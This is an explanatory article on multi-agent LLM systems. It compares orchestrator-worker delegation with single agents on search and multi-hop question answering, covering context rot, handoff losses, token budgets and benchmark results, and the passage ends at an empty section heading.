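# When delegating to sub-agents helps and when it hurts in LLM question answering

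## How an orchestrator and its workers answer a question

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. With access to a search engine, it can answer questions that its training data do not cover. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 42% of US adults said they use AI chatbots to search for information. Some of these systems use one model instance throughout, while others delegate, meaning that one instance splits the question into parts, sends each part to another instance, and builds the answer from the replies.

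Delegation sometimes raises the accuracy of the final answer and sometimes lowers it, even when the systems with and without delegation use the same model and tools. Researchers disagree about which result to expect. Much of the disagreement is about what each model instance receives, so we need a few terms to describe that.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model calls a tool such as web search, reads the result and chooses its next step. Its context is everything it can read at a given moment: the instructions, the question, its own earlier output and the tool results. The harness is the prompts, tools and control code around the model.

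### One question, two designs

Suppose the question is which of three rivers, the Danube, the Mekong or the Nile, crosses the most countries. The Danube flows through or along ten countries, the Mekong six, and the Nile four if one follows it down from Lake Victoria. Many web pages give eleven for the Nile, but that is the number of countries that share its drainage basin. The Danube's basin includes nineteen, so the Danube ranks first on either count, but comparing the Nile's basin count with the Danube's ten would wrongly put the Nile first.

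A single agent starts with the question, a short instruction and a description of its tools. It searches for the Danube and gets a list of titles, addresses and snippets. It opens a page, and the text is added to its context, including the counts of ten countries for the river and nineteen for the basin. Then it turns to the Mekong. If the first site refuses the connection, the error message is added to the context too, and the agent tries another site. When it gets to the Nile and finds the figure eleven, the Danube page is still in its context with both figures side by side, so the agent has a fair chance of noticing that eleven counts a basin. By the time it answers "the Danube", its context holds the full record of its search. This is also the design's weakness, because models tend to become less accurate as their context grows, an effect called context rot.

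In the other design, the question goes to an orchestrator. The one that Stojanovska and colleagues tested has no search tool. It can only write subtasks and send them to workers, which are separate instances of the same model with access to the web. (Other papers call the orchestrator a planner or lead agent, and the workers executors or subagents.) It is instructed to break the problem into "atomic subproblems", make each one self-contained, and leave the answering to the workers. A variant lets it answer from memory what it already knows. For the rivers, it might write: "How many countries does the Nile flow through or along? Count the main river, not the basin. Give the number and the names." It would write the same for the Danube and the Mekong.

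The worker on the Nile is given its subtask, its own standing instruction and its tools. It is not given the user's question or the names of the other rivers, and it is not told that a comparison will follow. It searches, opens a page or two, may find the figure eleven and discard it, and replies, "Four: Uganda, South Sudan, Sudan and Egypt." The orchestrator then writes the answer from the user's question, its three subtasks and the three short replies.

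Each message between orchestrator and worker, whether a subtask or a reply, is a handoff. The orchestrator does not receive the search results, the pages the worker read, the visits that failed or the worker's reasons for preferring four to eleven. In this experiment, workers are also told to skip the search if they are sure of the answer. Unless a worker mentions it, the orchestrator cannot tell whether a number came from a page or from the worker's memory.

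Commercial systems work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, the parent normally passes a worker only a prompt, without the parent's conversation or tool results, and the worker returns only its final message. The parent may then summarise that message in its own answer. A worker created as a "fork" also receives a copy of the conversation so far, but it still returns only its final message.

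Workers can leave a lot out of their replies. According to Anthropic, a worker uses tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) or more to explore, but its reply is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. In *MULTILOOP*, Gottesman, Yona and colleagues (2026) ran a plain orchestrator on hard search questions. On average, it started 10.9 workers per question, which took 152 steps in total. The orchestrator itself took 4.3 steps and received a list that paired each subtask with the worker's final reply. An orchestrator that read everything from its workers would lose less, but its context would fill up as a single agent's does.

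The wording of each subtask matters a great deal. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* lists what each subtask needs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In that system, the orchestrator saves a plan, starts several workers in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start another round. A separate agent adds the citations at the end.

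The two designs also often work under different limits. In *Lost in Delegation*, a single agent with three items to look up may run six searches and open nine pages. The orchestrator may call workers six times, and each worker gets its own two searches and three page visits, so the delegating system could run up to twelve searches and open up to eighteen pages. An equal-budget comparison removes this kind of difference by letting both systems use the same amount of computation, usually measured in tokens.

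Some multi-agent systems don't delegate in this sense. In voting, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as running the same task several times, each agent answers the whole question and a rule or judge decides on one answer. In the form of debate used in Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), two agents answer the whole question and criticise each other before a third model call gives the final answer.

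A system can also split questions without having an orchestrator choose the subtasks. If every question will compare three rivers, a programmer can write code that always starts three workers with the same template. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fixed workflows, which have predefined roles and communication rules, from runtime-generated ones, which create agents and assign their roles, context and tools while the system runs. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a fixed workflow may still fill in its workers' tasks from the question. But when an orchestrator chooses the subtasks at run time, a model writes their wording, which can be wrong in ways that a tested template would not be.

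### A model of one delegated item

Three things have to go right before a delegated item comes out right. The subtask must keep the meaning of the question; call the chance of that q. The worker must answer the subtask correctly, with chance w. And the orchestrator must keep the correct reply and carry it into the final answer undamaged, with chance k. If these chances are independent, the item is right with probability

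q × w × k.

Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.97, w = 0.93 and k = 0.97. Their product is 0.875. The baseline for comparison is the accuracy per item of a single agent that answers the whole question with the same model and tools. That accuracy is a single figure that already accounts for any misreadings and slips the agent makes.

| System | One item | Three items, all of which must be right |
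|---|---|---|
| Single agent at 0.80 per item | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Delegation (0.97 × 0.93 × 0.97) | 0.875 | 0.67 |
| Single agent at 0.90 per item | 0.90 | 0.73 |

With the same workers and the same handoffs, delegation beats the weaker baseline and loses to the stronger one. The two handoffs together preserve 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of what the workers get right. To break even, a worker's accuracy, w, must therefore be about 6% higher (in relative terms) than the single agent's would have been on the same item. That requires a w of 0.85 against a baseline of 0.80, and roughly 0.96 against a baseline of 0.90. If the baseline is above 0.94, even a perfect worker would not be enough. Although the worker and the single agent are the same model, w can exceed the baseline. The usual explanation is that the worker has a shorter context and only one thing to look up.

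The right-hand column applies to questions that need every item, such as a request for the number of countries on each river. The original river question can still be answered correctly despite some errors. If a worker wrongly reports five countries for the Mekong, the answer is still the Danube.

The model leaves out recovery from errors. An orchestrator that receives "eleven" for the Nile might find it odd and ask again, and a worker might work out what the user wanted despite a badly written subtask. Either would make delegation more accurate than the product. The model also makes the strong assumption that errors are independent, when an orchestrator that misunderstands the question may well misunderstand it in all three subtasks. If errors always affected all three items together, the chance of getting all three right would be 0.875, not 0.67. The product is useful for finding where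 a system loses correct answers, but not for predicting benchmark scores.

### Three ways to spoil an answer

Redefining the question means changing what it asks, for example the entity, the time window or the criterion. Suppose the orchestrator writes, for the Nile only, "How many countries share the Nile basin?" The worker correctly replies "eleven". The orchestrator compares eleven with ten and six and answers "the Nile", which is wrong even though every reply was true. In the model this is a failure of q, and better research by the workers would not fix it. An orchestrator can also change the question while it writes up the answer, in which case the loss is counted under k.

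Over-elaboration adds steps, checks or material that the question does not need, until they obscure or change the answer. Suppose the workers reply ten, six and four. The orchestrator could stop there, but it sends out more workers to trace how borders have moved since 1900 and to rank the rivers by length. It then writes a page of river geography with the Nile at the top because it is the longest. This lowers k, because the orchestrator had the right answer and did not keep it. Over-elaboration can lower w instead if the extra demands go into the subtask, since a worker with two searches and three page visits may use them up on lengths and dates.

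Caveat injection is the addition of unnecessary hedges or warnings to an answer, often carried over from a worker's reply. The Danube worker might reply, "Ten, although Moldova has only a few hundred metres of the bank and some lists may omit it." The caveat is true but doesn't affect the answer, since nine countries is still more than six. But the orchestrator writes, "Probably the Danube, though sources disagree and the ranking may depend on definitions." Any loss is again in k, and whether there is one depends on how the test scores a hedged answer.

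Papers on agent errors name and divide them differently. Gottesman and colleagues call the use of a wrong decision rule or time window "criterion mismatch", and losing track of the question's constraints "retrieval scope drift". They put endless checking under "bad orchestration", and long answers full of tables and caveats under "final answer composition". *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) has "candidate-scope" and "constraint-semantic" errors, which seem to partly overlap with redefining the question. None of these categories maps exactly onto q, w or k. For example, a worker that opens the right page but reads off the figure for the wrong year commits a criterion mismatch, but if the subtask was worded well, the failure is one of w. Error counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

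### What the tests measure, and the three positions

Every accuracy figure depends on a grader, the rule or model that marks a final answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Stojanovska and colleagues ask for short facts, such as the publication years of five books, and score the share of items that are right. Tran and Kiela give another LLM the question, the reference answer and the system's reply, and have it judge whether the reply contains the reference answer in substance.

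Other tests ask for a set of entities. Gottesman and colleagues use DeepSearchQA, Google's benchmark of 900 search questions, and count a reply as fully correct only if it names every entity in the reference set and no wrong ones. In the illustrative model, the same system scores 0.875 if each item earns credit separately and 0.67 if three items must all be right.

Research reports have no single reference answer, so Anthropic had an LLM grade them against a rubric for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. A report with one wrong number can still score well on most of these criteria.

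The date when the facts in a test became public also matters. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. An agent may correctly answer questions about earlier facts from memory, so the score reflects both memory and search. It has to search for later facts, and an orchestrator has to write subtasks about things missing from its training data.

The literature divides into roughly three positions on when to delegate. Anthropic makes the best-known case for delegation, arguing that on research questions with many independent directions, workers with separate contexts can search more widely and use more computation than one agent can. Tran and Kiela favor a single agent, arguing that on an equal budget, one agent that makes good use of its whole context should do at least as well as several agents that see only messages drawn from it. *Towards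 a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) holds that the structure of the task decides, with gains where the work divides into separate parts and losses where each step depends on the one before. In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic also advises developers to start with the simplest approach that works, and reports that teams have spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs only to find that better prompts for a single agent did equally well.

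## The case for delegating: fresh contexts, parallel search and more computation

Delegation makes up for what is lost in handoffs only if workers do their parts better than a single agent would, or together find information that one agent would never reach. Advocates give four reasons to expect this: each worker reads a short context for one task, several workers can follow separate leads at once, the system can use more computation than one agent, and each worker can have tools and instructions suited to its task.

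### Short, separate contexts

How much a short context helps depends on how bad context rot is. GraphWalks, a test from OpenAI, fills a model's context with a network of linked nodes and asks, for example, which nodes are a given number of links from a starting node. Answers get an F1 score, which is lower when the model misses correct nodes or lists wrong ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with contexts of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Between the same two lengths, the score fell from 85.9 to 68.1 for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and from 73.7 to 45.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

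These drops probably overstate the effect of length alone, because a longer context in this test also holds a bigger network to search. Scores also drop less for stronger models. When the task was only to name the nodes that link directly to a given one, Opus 4.8 lost 16 points between the two lengths and Mythos 5 lost 2.5. Context rot is therefore a real reason to delegate, but it has been getting weaker as a reason for simple lookups.

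Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in medicine, reported in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*. They gave four language models batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks, which asked for abstracts of cancer papers, fields from hospital discharge notes, or drug doses. In one setup, a single agent received the whole batch, with all the tools and up to ten turns per task. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had only the tool it needed, and then merged the replies. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

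With five tasks, the workers got 90.6% right and the single agent 73.1%. With eighty, the workers got 65.3% and the single agent 16.6%. The best of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini, stayed between 91.4% and 96% with workers at every batch size, but fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent. Some of the single agent's drop came from failed runs rather than bad reasoning, because several of its large batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B returned no usable output.

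The token counts are just as lopsided. For GPT-4.1-mini, the workers' total rose from 3,700 tokens at five tasks to 60,000 at eighty, while the single agent's rose from 25,000 to 3.9 million. The reason is that an agent normally reads its whole context again at every step. If it takes n steps and each adds c tokens, it reads about

c + 2c + … + nc = cn(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. Suppose each task takes one step. Going from 5 tasks to 80 then multiplies the single agent's reading by 216, whereas separate workers read only 16 times as much. The actual increases were about 156-fold and 16-fold.

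The eighty tasks in this experiment were unrelated, and that was clear without using a language model. A programmer could have written a loop that sent each task to a fresh model call and collected the answers, and this might have done as well.

Klang and colleagues ran no such arm, but their figures give a good idea of the answer. The workers used about 750 tokens per task at both ends of the range, as independent calls would. At five tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% in both arms, so for that model the gap at higher task counts comes from the load on the single agent, not from any skill in delegating. The tasks arrived already written, so the orchestrator had no question to interpret or split, and q in the model of one delegated item was close to 1 from the start.

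A loop might even have beaten the orchestrator. Each worker saw only one task, so the batch size should not have affected its accuracy. Yet the pooled accuracy of the delegating systems fell by 25 points as the batch grew. The most likely cause is the orchestrator, which had to read a longer list, route more tasks and merge more replies. Klang and colleagues credit "task partitioning" for the gain, but a loop also partitions tasks. Their study strongly supports using short contexts but gives little reason to have a model create them.

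### Parallel search

An orchestrator has more to do when it has to work out the tasks itself. In one test of its 2025 research system, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a US stock index. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. The multi-agent system split the question into tasks for its workers and found the correct names.

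On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 workers scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than Opus 4 working alone. Anthropic did not publish the two scores. Better workers are unlikely to explain the difference, since Sonnet 4 was generally weaker than Opus 4.

Parallel search could improve an answer by covering more of the question. An agent that gives up after thirty companies misses the rest, while workers with a few companies each have a manageable job. Parallel search could also reduce what Anthropic calls path dependency. A single agent that settles on a mistaken idea early will let that idea shape its later searches and how it reads the results. Workers that start from separate subtasks don't inherit each other's early guesses, although they do inherit any mistake in the orchestrator's plan.

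Delegating is also faster. Anthropic's early agents searched sequentially, which was "painfully slow". Its engineers then had the orchestrator start three to five workers at once and each worker use three or more tools at once. Together, these changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

These benefits depend on how the orchestrator divides the work. In Anthropic's system, when the orchestrator wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 workers for simple queries. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers only for complex research. Under these rules,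 the orchestrator would use at most a small team for the question about three rivers and a single agent to look up one river.

Running more workers at once does not always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as orchestrators of an "agent swarm", a group of workers that can run in parallel. Its measures include the average number of workers running at once and the speedup, which is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Workers that wait for each other or repeat each other's searches raise the average number running without increasing the speedup.

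Difficulty matters as well. In its June 2026 tests, Anthropic compared a team of ten agents with one agent on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about information that is hard to find on the web. It sorted the questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. On questions that those models got right at least half the time, the team was typically slower, with a median speed-up of 0.8. On the harder ones the median speed-up was 1.6, and the total time fell by a factor of 4.4 because the slowest questions gained the most. (Anthropic calculated these times from token counts, fixed processing speeds and measured tool time, so busy servers did not affect them.)

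The same tests suggest that fresh contexts can leave workers without useful information. In one harness, the orchestrator started new workers for each round and waited for all of them to finish. In two others, agents stayed alive throughout the question, kept what they had read and could message each other. At every level of accuracy, at least one of these two reached it faster and with fewer tokens than the harness with new workers. Anthropic's likely explanation for the token saving is that fresh workers have to spend tokens rediscovering what earlier workers had learned.

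### More computation

Anthropic explained its 2025 results by saying that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that any extra token is useful. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did. Still, if the analysis is roughly right, the workers helped mainly by getting more reading done. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent run used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

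In 2025, the size of a single agent's context limited how many of those tokens it could use. Anthropic's orchestrator saved its plan to a separate memory because its context was cut off beyond 200,000 tokens, whereas five workers had a context each. Since then, developers have given single agents another way to keep working, called compaction. When the context reaches a set length, the model replaces its earlier content with a summary. A summary can lose information too, but the agent that writes it has seen both the original question and the evidence.

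Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports BrowseComp results for both a single agent of this kind and a multi-agent system. The single agent could use up to 10 million tokens, with compaction every 50,000. Raising its limit from 1 million to 10 million made a substantial difference on very hard questions. The multi-agent system had an orchestrator that could only start workers. The orchestrator compacted its context at 50,000 tokens and could use 1 million in total, and each worker had a context of 200,000 tokens. This system answered 86.8% of the questions correctly, 2.8 percentage points more than the best single agent.

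On DeepSearchQA, whose questions ask for complete lists, the orchestrator and each worker could use up to 3 million tokens, again with compaction at 50,000. The system reached an F1 score of 92.5, against 91.3 for the best single agent. (Anthropic describes the gain as 1.4 points, but its own figures give 1.2.) Both scores come from single runs, and Anthropic gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points for later models on the same 900 questions, so the gain could easily be noise. By June, a better model, Mythos 5, scored 94.2 as a single agent with only 1 million tokens, more than Opus 4.6 had scored with workers.

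Later results on BrowseComp are more favourable to multi-agent systems. The table gives the best single-agent and multi-agent scores from each comparison.

| Model and date | Test | Single agent | Multi-agent | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | BrowseComp | 84.0% | 86.8% | Orchestrator without search tools |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | DeepSearchQA (F1) | 91.3 | 92.5 | Orchestrator without search tools |
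| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | BrowseComp | 88.0% | 93.3% | Lead agent with long-lived workers |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | BrowseComp | 90.5% | 93.6% | Ten peers who all see the question |

A gain from 88.0% to 93.3% removes more than two fifths of the errors. It came from a design quite unlike the one whose orchestrator can only delegate. The lead agent in the June test could search for itself and didn't have to wait for its workers. The workers saw only its instructions, not the original question, but they could ask for clarification by message.

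In July, Anthropic got its best score with Opus 5 from ten peer agents, while a lead agent with long-lived workers scored 2.8 points above the single agent. Both designs cost more than the single agent. Anthropic ran these tests on a pre-release configuration and treats the scores as a guide to how the designs compare, not to how well the released model performs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports multi-agent results only for a programming benchmark, where a team of five agents reached the same intermediate score in half the time, also at a higher cost.

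### Specialised tools and prompts

Workers can have different tools and instructions. For example, one can have a search tool and instructions for judging sources, while another has a program for calculations. This keeps irrelevant tool descriptions out of each context and leaves each worker with fewer choices to get wrong.

However, much of the benefit of good tools is available without delegation. Anthropic's engineers had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Agents that later used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, and a single agent could have used it too.

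*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialised workers could make up for a smaller model. The experiments used two Qwen3 models that are small by current standards, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The multi-agent system had an orchestrator, a shared memory, and three kinds of worker, for web search, writing and running code, and reading files. At each step, the orchestrator rebuilt a short summary of progress from the shared memory. The single agent had direct access to the tools but no such memory.

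The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants. Answering them often requires web searches or attached files. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the orchestrator, or the single agent, reasoned in writing before it acted.

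| System | GAIA | MuSiQue | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B single agent | 21.8 | 13.0 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| 8B with workers | 23.0 | 14.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 |
| 32B single agent | 23.0 | 15.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| 8B with workers, no shared memory | 21.8 | 18.0 | 50.5 | 36.7 |

On GAIA, the small system matched a single model four times its size. When the workers reasoned in writing too, it reached 24.8%, three questions ahead of the larger model. The larger model is slightly ahead on both MuSiQue and GPQA, so the table doesn't support the claim in the conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that small systems "consistently" beat much larger ones.

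The right comparison for judging delegation, though, is the 8B single agent, which the system beat by two of GAIA's 165 questions. Without written reasoning, the single agent scored higher, at 15.2% against 12.7%. Using larger models for the workers also made little difference. With a reasoning 8B orchestrator, the system scored 23.0% with 1.7B or 8B workers and 23.6% with 32B workers. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits such systems more than execution does.

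The workers can hardly explain the big gains, on GPQA and AIME, because the reasoning orchestrator called no tools on AIME and made only five calls for 198 questions on GPQA. The shared memory seems to matter more. Without it, the system's AIME score dropped to 36.7%, below the single agent's, and on GAIA the two designs tied. A developer could give a single agent a similar memory.

MuSiQue is the exception, and the most interesting result in favour of specialised workers. Here the system searched the web hundreds of times and did best without the shared memory, answering 18.0% of questions correctly against the single agent's 13.0%, or ten more out of 200. The sample is small, but the gain came on the kind of question that gave the workers something to do.

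### Delegation or spending?

The results in favour of delegation mix the effect of the design with the effect of a larger token budget, to different degrees. Anthropic's 90.2% figure is the hardest to interpret because its multi-agent systems typically used almost four times as many tokens as single agents. The February tests have a similar problem because the single agent was limited to 10 million tokens on BrowseComp, while Anthropic reported no limit on the number of workers, and therefore none on the total tokens the multi-agent system could use.

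The June and July tests of ten-agent teams were fairer because each member could use 1 million tokens, giving the team the same 10-million-token limit as the single agent. The team still scored 4.2 points higher with Mythos 5 and 3.1 points higher with Opus 5. But it may still have used more tokens, since a single agent can stop early while all ten members of a team use some. In February, Anthropic had found that its single agent stopped well short of the limit on most questions, and in June token use rose with the number of agents.

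Those teams also did not delegate in the usual sense, because every member saw the full question. Their results support parallel search by several agents, but they don't show that an orchestrator can write good subtasks. The June result with long-lived workers is better evidence that it can, since those workers depended on the lead agent's instructions, but that design had no cap on the number of workers.

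Extra computation cannot explain every gain. On the largest batches in the clinical study, GPT-4.1-mini's workers were far more accurate than the single agent and used one sixty-fifth as many tokens. The small system of Żywot and colleagues used 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per question, while the 8B single agent with written reasoning used 19,500. In both cases the gain came from keeping contexts short, which a loop or a running summary can also do.

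Speed is the benefit most clearly due to having several agents. A single agent has to take most of its steps in sequence, so a bigger token budget makes it slower. With Opus 5, the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with the 10-million-token limit. A user waiting for an answer may find that worth the cost even if accuracy stays the same. Testing whether delegation itself improves accuracy requires equal-budget comparisons, and Tran and Kiela's favoured the single agent.

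## The case for a single agent: every handoff loses information

Tran and Kiela had a theoretical reason to expect this result. A worker writes its reply from what it has read, so the reply cannot contain more information about the answer than the reading did. The data processing inequality in information theory is the exact version of this idea. The case for a single agent rests mainly on this inequality, which rules out gaining information in a handoff but does not prove that every handoff loses some.

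### The data processing inequality

Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context of the agent that gathered the evidence, and M the message that this agent sends on. The agent writes M from C, perhaps with some randomness, and has no other way of learning about Y. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Here I(Y; C) is the mutual information between the answer Y and the context C, or how much a reader learns about Y by reading C. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | C), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty remaining afterwards. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(Y; M) is the same quantity for a reader who has only the message M.

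A similar inequality holds for errors. Let P(C) be the lowest error rate that any reader of C could achieve, and P(M) the lowest for any reader of M. Then P(C) ≤ P(M), because someone who has C can write the message M from it and then decide exactly as the best reader of M would. They may do better if the message left out something useful.

In the question about three rivers, C is the context of the worker researching the Nile. It holds the pages with the figures four and eleven, and the worker's reasons for choosing four. M is the worker's reply, "Four: Uganda, South Sudan, Sudan and Egypt." The orchestrator also has the user's question, but this gives it no advantage over a single agent, which has the question too.

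If the reply contains everything in the pages that bears on the answer, M is as good as C and the handoff loses nothing. Even when a reply does lose information, the loss matters only if the missing information would have changed the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that workers' yes-or-no replies are right 95% of the time when they come from a web page and 60% when they come from memory, that half come from each, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A reply that mentions its origin then carries 0.37 bits about the answer, and a bare reply carries 0.23. If the orchestrator has only one reply, losing the 0.14 bits doesn't reduce its accuracy, because its best policy is to believe the reply whatever its origin. It will be right 77.5% of the time either way.

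Now suppose two workers reply independently on the same point. If the orchestrator knows whether each reply came from a page or from memory, it can trust the page when the two disagree, and it is right 86% of the time. If it doesn't know, it has to pick at random between conflicting replies, and its accuracy stays at 77.5%. Stating the source in each reply would take only a few words and recover the whole difference, so the inequality supports better messages as much as fewer agents.

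### Where the argument stops

An ideal reader that uses everything in C would achieve the lowest possible error rate. Real models don't use everything in C, because of context rot. Tran and Kiela represent this by giving the single agent a degraded context, C′, in place of C. I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M) still holds, but I(Y; C′) may be smaller than I(Y; M), because the workers wrote M from a better text than C′. A model can then answer more accurately from the short message M than from the long context.

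An ideal reader also has unlimited computation. A large number determines its prime factors, so a message that lists them adds no information in this sense, but it may save a real model a lot of work. A worker that adds up a long table for the orchestrator helps in the same way, and the inequality doesn't measure that help.

A more important limit applies to systems that search the web. The inequality compares a message with the evidence behind it, so it doesn't cover two systems that have read different things. If ten workers open sixty pages between them, the theory guarantees that an ideal agent with all sixty pages could match them, but not that an agent that stopped after fifteen could. In Anthropic's test on the board members of S&P 500 companies, the workers apparently won by finding names that the single agent never reached.

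### Tran and Kiela's equal-budget test

Tran and Kiela tested the theory on multi-hop questions, which require a chain of facts to answer, such as where the director of a certain film was born. They used the FRAMES question set and 1,175 questions from MuSiQue that each need four facts. The models were given no tools or documents, so they had to answer from memory. They were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind today's best models.

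Each system had the same budget for thinking tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. The budget ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens and didn't include prompts or final answers. The single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while the multi-agent systems divided it among their workers.

In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each worker reads the outputs of the workers before it. In the subtask-parallel design, which is closest to an orchestrator with parallel workers, the planner writes independent subtasks. Workers in both designs can also read the original question, which gives them some protection against a badly worded subtask. In the other three designs, several agents work on the whole question. Agents in the first have different roles, such as solver and sceptic, and agents in the second debate. In the third, the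 ensemble, a judge picks the best of several independent answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
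| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, most of the multi-agent designs beat the single agent, but Tran and Kiela set this result aside because no system can reason usefully in so little text. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads every other design by at least three points. At 10,000 tokens, the designs whose agents work on the whole question come within a point of it. The two designs that divide the question still trail by about three and four points, as one would expect if splitting a chain of reasoning across messages causes the loss.

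Tran and Kiela conclude that above 100 tokens the single agent always scores best or statistically ties with the best system. Their own results contain several exceptions, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES with 500 tokens, the sequential system scored 66.0% and the single agent 60.0%. On MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent at every budget above 100 tokens, usually by more than the margin of error. The gap was widest at 5,000 tokens, where debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. A variant of the single agent, prompted to weigh several interpretations of the question before answering, scored 45.5% at that budget, statistically tied with debate. It was clearly behind debate at 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

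The token budgets were upper limits, and the systems used different amounts of them. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on FRAMES, DeepSeek as a single agent used 960 tokens on average and answered 45.6% of questions correctly, while the ensemble used 3,163 and answered 45.8% correctly. The single agent often used less computation to get its result, which strengthens the case for it.

Token counts for Gemini are less reliable. Google treats the budget as a guide, and the count it reports can differ widely from the thinking it shows. At the 10,000-token limit on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 1,687 thinking tokens as a single agent but showed only about 359. The sequential system showed about 977. The two open models give firmer evidence, though the size of the single agent's advantage varied a lot between them. On MuSiQue at the highest budget, the single agent beat the subtask-parallel system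 by 9.8 points with DeepSeek and by 1.7 with Qwen3.

An analysis of individual MuSiQue questions suggests how the sequential system lost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent alone was right on 124 questions, and the sequential system alone was right on 72. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drew it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the sequential system got wrong, the correct answer appeared in its thinking but not in its final answer. In the model of one delegated item, k represents this kind of failure. The same thing happened to the single agent in 9 of the 72 questions that only it got wrong.

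With newer models, the difference in accuracy almost disappears. When Tran and Kiela removed the limit on thinking, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% in the sequential design. On that evidence, the reason to prefer a single agent is that it is simpler and costs less.

The theory also predicts that multi-agent systems will catch up when the single agent's context is bad enough. To test this, Tran and Kiela let Qwen3 think for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the text of its thoughts, and had it answer from the damaged version. They did the same to the sequential system. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% on MuSiQue and the sequential system scored 22.9%. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced half the tokens with random ones, but when they replaced 70%, the sequential system led with 22.5% to the single agent's 20.0%. The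 sequential system also led when they masked 70% of the words, though by less. When they deleted 70% of the words instead, or added up to 30 irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead.

This confirms that a reversal is possible, but the damage is unlike ordinary context rot, because no search agent has to work from text in which most words are random. Readable but irrelevant sentences are closer to what an agent picks up while browsing, and with 30 of them the single agent still led by 2.3 points. However, a long search can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than 30 sentences.

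The absence of tools is a bigger problem for applying these results to search. Workers could not find any information that the single agent didn't already have, so the experiment tested the theory where its assumptions hold best. The results are good evidence against splitting up a chain of reasoning, but they have little bearing on whether ten workers with a search engine would find more than one worker would.

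### Adding roles without adding evidence

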